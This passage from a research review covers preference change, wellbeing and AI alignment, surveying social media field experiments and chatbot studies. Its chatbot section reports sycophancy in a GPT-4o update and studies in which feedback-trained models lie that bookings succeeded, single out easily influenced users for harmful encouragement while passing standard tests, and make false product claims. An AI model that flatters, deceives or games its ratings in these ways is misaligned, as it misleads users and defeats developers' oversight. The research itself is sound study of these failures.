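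The formula would recommend recovery over addiction only if the person gave a recovered self more weight than an addicted one, and it provides no reason to do so. Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's framework a significant step forward but raise two other problems. First, if people reconsider the weights at every decision, their plans may become inconsistent. Second, a person's present scores may already reflect how much they care about their future selves. For example, Bob's −100 may include his opinion of the happy conspiracy theorist he could become.

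Nora Ammann looks at how a change in values comes about instead of averaging the person's judgements before and after it. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, she argues that human values can change in legitimate or illegitimate ways, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how they change. It can therefore be wrong for a system to prevent a legitimate change as well as to cause an illegitimate one. For example, an assistant could wrongly prevent a legitimate change if it kept offering cigarettes to someone who was starting to lose interest in them, even if it had played no part in the original addiction.

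Ammann suggests judging a change partly by how far the person determined it themselves. This criterion distinguishes our two cases better than any of the formulas. A feed that gradually builds up a craving gives the user little say, whereas people who seek treatment and stick with it largely direct their own recovery. The criterion works less well when someone enters treatment because a court ordered it or a spouse threatened to leave, and is grateful a year later. Alice's case is also difficult, because she may have chosen freely both when she asked to restrict her later self and when she asked to lift the restriction.

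### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that designers should govern how systems influence preferences, rather than try to avoid influencing them. People form preferences partly through the tools they use, so some influence is unavoidable. Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD because it would probably recommend inaction in most real situations.

Their model separates the person's beliefs from their preferences, which it divides into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. It also separates what the system does from how its designers present information and options. The system tries to increase an estimate of the person's wellbeing, but only by policies that satisfy five constraints:

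1. Inner coherence. At each step, the system measures how much the layers of preference disagree. The total, which may give less weight to distant steps, must stay below a limit.
2. Reflective endorsement. The person's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, as judged at the end, must stay below a limit.
3. Bounded influence. At each step, the system measures how far the person's expected preferences are from what they would have been under a baseline policy. The gap must never exceed one limit, and the sum of the gaps must not exceed another.
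4. Epistemic integrity. The system must not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences.
5. Empowerment under uncertainty. The less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should preserve their future options.

Bounded influence limits addiction and recovery equally. Suppose a feed strengthens a craving by half a point a week, while in the baseline the craving stays the same. The weekly gaps are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on, and after six weeks they add up to 10.5. With a limit of 10, the system would have to stop before then. But a treatment that weakened an established craving by half a point a week would reach the limit just as quickly. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for addiction. They allow other baselines, such as a human tutor for educational software. For addiction, the baseline might be what a good doctor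 would achieve, and leaving the craving alone would then count as a departure from it. But anyone who chose that baseline would already have decided that recovery was an improvement.

The other constraints distinguish the cases better, but they depend on how the addict feels about the habit. Addicts who hate their habit have conflicting preferences, so recovery should eventually make those preferences more coherent, although withdrawal may worsen the conflict first. Willing addicts have little conflict and would endorse the habit at the end. If they also know the facts, and the system has little uncertainty about what they want, there is little reason for it to intervene apart from its estimate of their wellbeing.

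Alice's assistant would satisfy some of the constraints for the wrong reasons. Soothing her worries removes the conflict between her health goals and her appetite, and she endorses the result. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward here, because both rely on a judgement that the system may have shaped. Epistemic integrity would stop the assistant from telling her that fast food is harmless, but not from changing the subject whenever she mentioned her health, as long as her beliefs stayed accurate. Bounded influence might prevent that, if the designers could estimate how she would have changed without the assistant.

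Kanwal and Tran present their proposal as a sketch and report no experiments. They leave open how to measure disagreement between layers, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. They say these choices involve value judgements as well as facts. Their constraints are more useful as a list of things to monitor than as a definition of legitimate change.

### Alice's second request

Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct objective for people who change, but they point out that people often help each other acceptably without one. A friend of Alice's would probably ask why she had changed her mind. If her doctor had told her that the diet was unnecessary, her original reason would no longer apply, and the assistant could order the food. If she was just hungry at ten at night, this would be the situation she had asked for help with.

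Alice might instead say that she now cares more about enjoying her meals than about living as long as possible. It would then matter how much the assistant had influenced the change. Developers could estimate its usual influence by randomly assigning consenting users to an assistant that reassures them or one that gives plain information, then comparing how many drop their diets. If the reassured users dropped their diets much more often, the developers would have good grounds to stop the reassurance and to put less trust in Alice's new view. If there was no difference, they would have less reason to suspect that the assistant had talked her into it.

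The assistant could also let Alice cancel her original instruction after a waiting period of, say, a week, during which it neither reassured nor lectured her. This would protect the earlier Alice from a passing craving without binding the later one indefinitely. If she still wanted the fast food after that, the assistant would order it despite her earlier instruction to refuse.

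## What experiments on social media show

A randomised test like the one suggested for Alice's assistant is also the best way to find out how much choice, judgement and wellbeing differ on social media. Comparing heavy users with light ones is unreliable, because unhappy people may use an app more for reasons unrelated to it. Researchers have therefore paid people to use social media less or leave it, and have reordered users' feeds.

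### Paying people to cut down

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in the spring of 2020 for *Digital Addiction* (2021). An app recorded that participants spent a combined average of 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers then randomly assigned each of two ways to reduce this time, a bonus and a tool for setting limits.

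The bonus lasted three weeks and paid about $2.50 for each hour of use that people gave up. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, people who had received the bonus still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the next three weeks they used them 12 minutes a day less. This fits Becker and Murphy's idea that using something less now makes it less appealing later.

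Another of Becker and Murphy's predictions was less accurate. Participants learned about the bonus three weeks before it began, so a rational addict would have started cutting down at once to make the paid weeks easier. They cut down by only about 5 minutes a day, roughly an eighth of what the researchers' model predicted for people who took their habits fully into account. Yet when asked, they correctly predicted that the bonus would have lasting effects. They seem to have understood how habits work without acting on that understanding. A system that checked only for present bias and false beliefs would miss this kind of mistake.

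The second group of participants could set a daily limit for each app, and any change took effect the next day. Some could get extra time after a delay of up to 20 minutes, while others could not extend a limit at all. Although nobody paid them to set limits, the tool reduced their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. In the last three weeks, 78% still had limits low enough to have restricted their original use. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, whereas a person with no self-control problem would give up nothing. They spent about half of the saved time on other apps on the same phone.

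Allcott and colleagues also estimated how much people would use the six apps in the long run if they had no self-control problems. In their model, a self-control problem is whatever makes people use an app more in the moment than they would have chosen in advance. They estimated that removing it would directly reduce use by 22 minutes a day. Habits would then weaken, bringing the total reduction to 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use.

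That figure depends on the model's assumptions, including how quickly habits fade. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting their limits, which probably made the tool more effective than it would be in an app store. The figure also averages over people who differed widely. At the start, 42% said they used their phones the right amount, while those who said they used them too much wanted to cut down by about a third.

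The experiment is stronger evidence that people have a planning self than that this self is right about what is good for them. Many people make plans, break them and accept help in keeping them. But the 31% measures the gap between plans and behaviour, not harm. The bonus raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person is from the average), mainly because people concentrated better. Neither the bonus nor the limits clearly changed happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

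### Leaving Facebook or Instagram

Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether measure wellbeing more directly. In a study published in 2020, Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. Wellbeing improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, and those who had felt worst beforehand gained most. The study had about 1,600 participants, too few to measure such a small effect precisely.

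*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger version, run before the 2020 US election with Meta, which owns both platforms. A random 27% of participants received $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks. The others received $25 to do so for only the first week, so the experiment measures the effect of five additional weeks. Afterwards, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious in the past four weeks.

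| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Improvement in emotional state (standard deviations) | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Where this would move someone at the 50th percentile | 52.4th percentile | 51.6th percentile |
| Size compared with the average psychological intervention | 22% | 15% |
| Reduction in use of the platform's app | 37 minutes a day | 20 minutes a day |
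| Reduction in use of all phone apps | 9 minutes a day | Too small to detect |

Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the improvement is equivalent to about 4 people in 100 feeling happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Instagram result did not meet the researchers' significance threshold after they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

People spent most of the time they saved on other apps, so the experiment mainly compares Facebook and Instagram with whatever replaced them and is weaker evidence about giving up social media entirely. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and those who would not leave for $25 a week could not take part. The average may also hide larger effects in some groups. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 standard deviations, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.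 Heavier users did not clearly gain more than lighter ones, so hours of use would be a poor guide to who would benefit from leaving.

The participants wanted money to leave a platform and then felt slightly better without it. This somewhat supports the view that wellbeing differs from satisfied preference, but it doesn't prove that using the platform was a mistake. People may reasonably accept a slightly worse mood in exchange for news and contact with friends. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2024), which covers the same experiment, reports that leaving Facebook reduced people's knowledge of general news and that leaving either platform reduced their political participation, mostly online. A hedonist would count the weeks away as a small gain, but someone who thinks knowledge and civic life are also part of wellbeing might count them as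 a loss.

### Asking people about each tweet

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the tweets Twitter's algorithm selects match what people say they want to see. The study recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants saw these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

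Users liked the tweets chosen by the algorithm only slightly more than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and liked the political tweets it chose less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's tweets were angrier and more often expressed hostility towards the other political side. Reading its chosen political tweets made users feel worse about that side. Users' choices of which accounts to follow cannot alone explain the difference.

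Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the same twenty or so tweets. They scored a tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, which is encouraging for the use of stated rather than revealed preferences.

However, almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People wanted to see less hostility towards their own side but were often content to see it aimed at their opponents. The Facebook audit mentioned earlier suggested that users favoured their own race automatically and would correct this when asked, whereas favouring one's own political side seems at least partly deliberate.

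This is a problem for a system that defers to what people endorse, because someone can endorse a feed that makes them think worse of their neighbours. People might answer differently if they reflected on what sort of citizen they wanted to be, rather than giving a quick yes or no about a tweet, but the experiment gives no evidence that they would. It also doesn't show that readers are harmed by hostility they endorse. The harm may fall mainly on other people, in which case even a perfect model of the reader's wellbeing would not remove it.

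A simple tie-breaking rule solves part of the problem. Suppose a reader says yes to 14 of 20 tweets, and 4 of the 14 attack the other side. A system that picks ten of the 14 at random will include about three attacks. If it leaves out the four attacks instead, the reader will still get ten tweets they said they wanted. When Milli and colleagues broke ties this way, hostile content fell sharply, and people did not see more content from their own side.

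The test had so few tweets to choose from that it could not show what a platform would find among millions. Half of the candidates came from Twitter's algorithm, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. They rated each tweet in a survey, whereas people scrolling through a feed can skip most of what they see.

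### When users would rather nobody had the app

The gaps between choice and benefit described so far could all come from temptation, habit or thoughtless clicking. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) describes a gap that would exist even among people with perfect self-control.

Researchers asked American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. After excluding people who failed attention checks or regretted their answers, they had 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. Each student valued three situations, knowing that the researchers might carry out their choices.

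| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student leaves after the researchers have offered other participating students money to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participating students leave, including this one | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The amounts are averages. About 60% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users would have paid something to have everyone leave the platform. The average payment for TikTok rises to $43 when students who don't use it are included (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026, *Product market traps in social media*).

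A student whose valuations match the TikTok averages would use the app even though they wish it did not exist. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to them, being on TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24. Being the only one without it is worth $55 less, or −$79, so the student joins. If everyone reasons the same way, they all end up at −$24 when they could have had $0.

The student in this example correctly picks the better of the two available options, without being weak-willed or misinformed. They would most like a campus without TikTok, but no individual can choose that. When asked why they used a platform they wished did not exist, people most often cited fear of missing out. By contrast, students on average wanted to keep navigation apps, which put less pressure on people who don't use them, even when everyone else would lose them too.

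A system that inferred value from choices would conclude that TikTok was worth $55 to this student. Modelling the student's mistakes would not help, because the student is not making any, and a better-informed version of the student would also join. Preferences can still describe the situation if they cover whole futures, as Stuart Russell proposes, because the student prefers a future without TikTok to this one. But the system would have to ask about that preference, since nothing the student does on the app reveals it. Sugden's criterion of opportunity has a similar difficulty, because the student is free to leave, but a market that sells to one person at a time cannot easily offer a campus where everyone has left.

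If the student's valuations are right, a lock that helped them quit alone would also make them worse off, taking them from −$24 to −$79. The deactivation experiments cast some doubt on this, since people who left while most of their friends stayed felt slightly better. Students may overestimate how bad missing out would be, or they may care about belonging in ways that questions about mood don't measure. The experiments also studied different people from those who gave the valuations. Paying scattered individuals to leave cannot show what would happen if a whole campus left together.

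Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who began the surveys agreed to take part, and the sample was mostly female. Those who refused seem to like the apps more. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would rather live in a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. Students put the chance that the Instagram shutdown would happen at only about 45%, although those who thought it more likely were more in favour of it.

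### What platforms learned from surveys and other signals

Platforms have run far more experiments than academics, but publish few of them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) pools the knowledge of 18 people from seven platforms, three universities and an institute, and matches it with public evidence where possible.

Ranking by predicted engagement makes people use a platform more. When Facebook and Instagram switched some users to feeds mostly in date order in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter users whom the company kept on a date-ordered feed for years saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. Yet in the audit by Milli and colleagues, people said they liked the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than recent ones, so a large increase in use can accompany a small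 increase in how much people say they value what they see.

Other signals can reduce use at first and increase it later. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. For a random group of users, Facebook removed many of the signals that penalised low-quality posts. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. A platform that judged either change by a two-week test would have drawn the wrong conclusion, even if it cared only about use.

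Five of the seven platforms also ranked posts partly by how they expected users to answer survey questions, such as whether a post was worth their time. Few people see any given survey, so a model has to predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, so the predictions explained about 4% of the variation. Answers also depend on the question. "Worth your time" is such an easy standard to meet that most answers are 4 or 5 out of 5, and people answer differently when asked whether a post is good for the world than when asked whether they like it.

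Even these weak predictions seem useful. Several platforms found that at least one of their survey models correlated with users returning over the long term, although Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this. After Facebook engineers used clicks on the small cross that hides a post to predict what people would dislike, users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content became 8% to 10% less common.

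On most platforms, no more than a few per cent of users adjust their feeds with any control other than following accounts. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. Neither figure shows what users want, for the same reason that Joe's choice of cake or fruit did not show which he preferred.

These findings show that a platform can serve people's considered judgements without losing users, but they are less useful for optimising wellbeing itself. Changes to ranking typically moved broad measures of wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. As calculated earlier, detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,300 people in each group. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its 2018 change in favour of "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in general wellbeing.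 Small average effects could still hide serious effects on a few users, such as someone with an eating disorder whose feed is full of diet videos.

The bonus in *Digital Addiction* had lasting effects, which suggests that people return partly out of habit. This adds to the earlier doubt about treating return visits as a sign of usefulness.

### Re-ranking feeds by other aims

Browser extensions now let researchers reorder real feeds without a platform's help. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), researchers ranked people's own X feeds by the values they had reported in a questionnaire, then showed each person this feed and the usual one, unlabelled. People could tell the two apart, though less easily when the ranking combined values in more complicated ways. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, 2026) describes an extension that lets users re-rank X as they browse by combining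 values from a library of 78. Studies with 12 and 257 people suggested that users' needs vary enough to require a library that large.

Both projects support the view that systems should serve what people endorse, by showing that engineers can build a working feed from people's stated values. But people may recognise their values in a feed without being better off with it or still wanting it a month later.

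Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, to test feeds designed around aims that researchers had chosen. For six months around the 2024 US election, they randomly assigned 9,386 Facebook, Reddit and X users to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another added reliable news. On average, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Daily use fell on Facebook and Reddit and rose on X, by less than half a minute in each case.

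The alternative feeds had no detectable effect on wellbeing, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Six months should be long enough for users to adjust, so the study's length probably doesn't explain the lack of effect. But the extension worked only on computers, so people's phones were unchanged. A feed can apparently be a little better for society without being better for the person reading it, which is a reason to keep social aims separate from estimates of the user's own good.

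An experiment on a large short-video platform comes closest to the case of the late-night viewer. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign in which celebrities recorded short videos urging people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked these videos higher for a random group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

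The researchers' explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they would watch. When those users watched the bedtime reminders, it inferred that they wanted more celebrity videos and recommended them. Luo and colleagues describe this as correcting a mistaken estimate of people's tastes. They may be right, but the data would look the same if users watched the extra videos because they were tempting late at night.

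Kleinberg and colleagues calculated that breaks could help users, but they assumed that a break would not tempt anyone to keep watching. These reminders did tempt some users to keep watching, and the recommender continued to learn from users' responses. A platform that wanted its reminders to serve the planning self would have to make them dull, exclude responses to them from the recommender's training data, and check for several weeks whether people were going to bed.

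## What experiments on chatbots show

Developers train chatbots on paid raters' comparisons of answers and on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Both methods assume that if someone likes an answer just after reading it, the answer was good for them. This assumption fails most obviously when a chatbot is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters the user excessively.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

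On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company responded to the model's behaviour by changing its standing instructions on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

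OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several reward signals score each answer during training for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like it, and that the weights on these signals shape how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

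Each change had looked beneficial by itself. To see how that could happen, suppose the overall score puts a frank answer 0.6 points ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes narrows the gap by 0.25. With any one change, the frank answer still leads by 0.35. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.15 and training begins to favour it. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.)

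Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests, asked expert staff to try the model, and gave it to a small number of users. The standard tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some experts said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction, which it later admitted was a mistake. The user trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ratings. The company has since promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when these measures look good.

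The episode shows that users can like a model that its developer considers worse. OpenAI's account includes no measurements of how the update affected users, so we can't tell from it how much harm the update did.

### What flattery does to people's judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often chatbots flatter people and how the flattery affects them. They gave 11 models requests for advice, descriptions of harmful acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average. Over the whole test, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list GPT-5, GPT-4o,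 Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash among the models, and say the tests ran between March and August 2025.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had found them at fault, and read an AI's answer that either supported them or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the model to treat the participant's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified. The table compares people who received flattery with people who received criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

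| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | 2.04 higher | 1.53 higher | 1.04 higher |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | 1.45 lower | 1.03 lower | 0.49 lower |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Yet people rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the live chats, they also trusted the flattering model more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

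In the second experiment, participants who thought an AI had written the answer trusted it less than those who thought a person had, but it swayed them just as much. Participants also described the flattering model as fair or objective about as often as the critical one. In the live experiment, participants wrote down their impressions of the model before rating it, so a few minutes' thought was not enough to remove the preference for flattery. A system that deferred to what people endorse on reflection would need to prompt better reflection than this.

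The experiments had no neutral version of the AI, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves rather than from flattery making them confident. Cheng and colleagues report that people often took neutral answers as approval. The live experiment asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants who became surer of themselves may have been right. The experiment shows that people rate an AI higher when it takes their side, whether or not they deserve its support, so those ratings are poor evidence of good advice.

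The research measured intentions shortly after a single exchange and didn't follow up on anyone's relationships. As with hostile tweets about political opponents, much of the harm may fall on someone else, here the person who never gets an apology.

### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

Cheng and colleagues warn that training on people's ratings could make sycophancy worse. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested a more extreme version of this idea in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the researchers trained it to produce more answers like those the users rated especially highly and fewer like those they rated especially badly. The next round started with the newly trained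 model.

The experiments used four kinds of conversation: emotional support, travel bookings, advice on risky decisions, and politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the travel conversations, for example, the booking tool failed, and users gave poor ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of travelling.

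Not everyone would reward bad advice, so for the emotional-support conversations the researchers made only some users easy to influence. These users gave good ratings when the model encouraged habits that were bad for them, while the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were easy to influence, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and give harmful encouragement only to them.

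A simple calculation shows why training favours this. Suppose 98% of users rate sound advice at 0.8 and harmful encouragement at 0.1, while the other 2% rate sound advice at 0.2 and harmful encouragement at 0.9.

| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.788 |
| Encourages everyone | 0.116 |
| Gives sound advice to most and encourages the 2% | 0.802 |

Targeting the minority raises the average by only 0.014, so a developer watching the average would barely notice, even though the model would treat one user in fifty completely differently. The model also scored the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, because those tests contained few of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

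Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety training did little to change the behaviour, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the data, but it improved the model's test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, however, the trained model replaced false claims of success with subtler attempts to discourage people from booking.

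The researchers also asked one of the trained models to reason in writing before it answered. It nearly always justified harmful encouragement by appealing to the user's wellbeing. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, but the result means that developers can't take a model's stated concern for someone's wellbeing as evidence that it is serving that person.

Language models played all the users in these experiments, and the researchers decided which users would reward bad advice. The results therefore show what this kind of training can produce if some users respond this way, but not how many real users do. The same behaviour also emerged in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

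### Which conversations real users approve of

Anthropic has looked for related patterns among its own users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This definition is close to the view that people's reflective values are what count, but it also includes accurate beliefs.

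A single conversation seldom reveals someone's values, so the study mostly measured the risk of disempowerment. This risk arises, for example, when a chatbot confirms a user's belief in a conspiracy against them, calls a partner toxic, or writes a breakup message for the user to send word for word. Anthropic estimates that severe risk occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried some moderate or severe risk. Users usually asked for these answers and seldom resisted them.

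Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings for such conversations with the average for all rated conversations.

| What the conversation affected | Moderate or severe risk | Signs that disempowerment had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
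| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

The low ratings in the last column are weaker evidence than they look that people stop approving of these conversations once they live with the results. The researchers often identified these cases from expressions of regret, such as a user saying a message they had sent "wasn't me", and people who say they regret following advice tend to rate it badly. The result for beliefs is more informative. Users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them, for instance by ending relationships, still gave good ratings. People who act on bad advice have no reason to change their opinion of it if they never find out it was wrong.

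Only a minority of users press the button, so their ratings also support few conclusions about all users, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. Some users may have good reasons to hand over a decision. Someone who hates writing difficult messages might still be glad of a script a year later, but the study would have counted the conversation as risky if they relied heavily on the script. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference isn't always disempowering, and that the high ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer.

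They also examined a preference model, which is a reward function learned from people's judgements of answers. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers generated 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, then checked whether choosing the answers that the model scored highest changed the proportion of disempowering ones. It made little difference. Users appeared to like disempowering answers, but this preference model neither favoured nor discouraged them.

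### Asking people after they know the consequences

If people approve of bad advice because they can't see where it leads, a developer could wait until they can. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, developed a method that simulates the wait. They call it reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, and tested it on chatbots that advise people about products, restaurants and courses. In the shopping version, it works as follows:

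1. A simulated customer with a particular requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see their specifications but the customer can't.
2. The customer buys one of them or nothing.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering whether the television has 8K resolution.
4. An evaluator, played by the same language model, compares two such interactions, taking the outcomes into account, and picks the better one.
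5. The developer trains the chatbot on these judgements by a standard method.

Ordinary training on immediate feedback leaves out the third step, so the evaluator has to guess how the purchase will turn out. The difference between the two methods is roughly

immediate value = Σ b(s) · U(s)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) · U(s)

where s is a possible outcome, U(s) is its value to the customer, b(s) is the probability that the customer gives it after talking to the chatbot, and P(s) is the probability that the simulator gives it. The sign Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. A chatbot can raise the immediate value by changing b, which means making the customer more optimistic. It can't change P by talking, because the simulator doesn't see what it said. It can raise the hindsight value only by helping the customer make a better choice.

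Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution. Buying one of them is worth −1, buying one with 8K would be worth 1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot falsely claims that one of them has 8K resolution and the customer is 90% convinced, the immediate value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the chatbot answers honestly, the customer buys nothing, which is worth 0. Immediate feedback therefore rewards the false claim. In hindsight, the false claim is worth −1 and the honest answer is still worth 0, so training on hindsight feedback favours honesty.

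The chatbots behaved much as this example suggests. As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose while the real value of customers' choices fell below zero. Both rose when the chatbots were trained on hindsight feedback. Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with the help of a version of Llama-3-8B trained on either immediate or hindsight feedback. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and those who had bought something could return it.

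| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost identical, so they did not indicate which chatbot served people better. The ratings correlated significantly with the value of people's choices for one chatbot, but not for the one trained on immediate feedback. This suggests that approval can be informative until a developer trains a system to increase it.

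The method's main weakness is that it relies on simulated consequences. This hardly matters for shopping, because a television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, and the experimenters had told each participant what to want. To judge advice about ending a relationship, a simulator would have to predict how two people's lives would go and what each of them would think about it. The simulator's mistakes would give the chatbot no reason to deceive anyone, but they could still teach it to give bad advice. For example, a simulator that predicted relief after every breakup would train a chatbot to recommend breakups. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex situations with many stages will need more adaptable simulations.

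Even a perfect simulation wouldn't help if the chatbot had influenced the later judgement, as Alice's assistant did. A shopper who requires 8K resolution still requires it after the purchase, but someone who has relied on a chatbot for a year may now want different things from life.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

Longer trials can measure how people are doing instead of whether they liked an answer. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

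Differences between the groups were tiny. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people who used either voice ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than text users on a four-point scale, and 0.07 to 0.11 points less emotionally dependent on the chatbot on a five-point scale. These advantages shrank among people who talked for longer. People assigned personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own, but 0.06 points less dependent.

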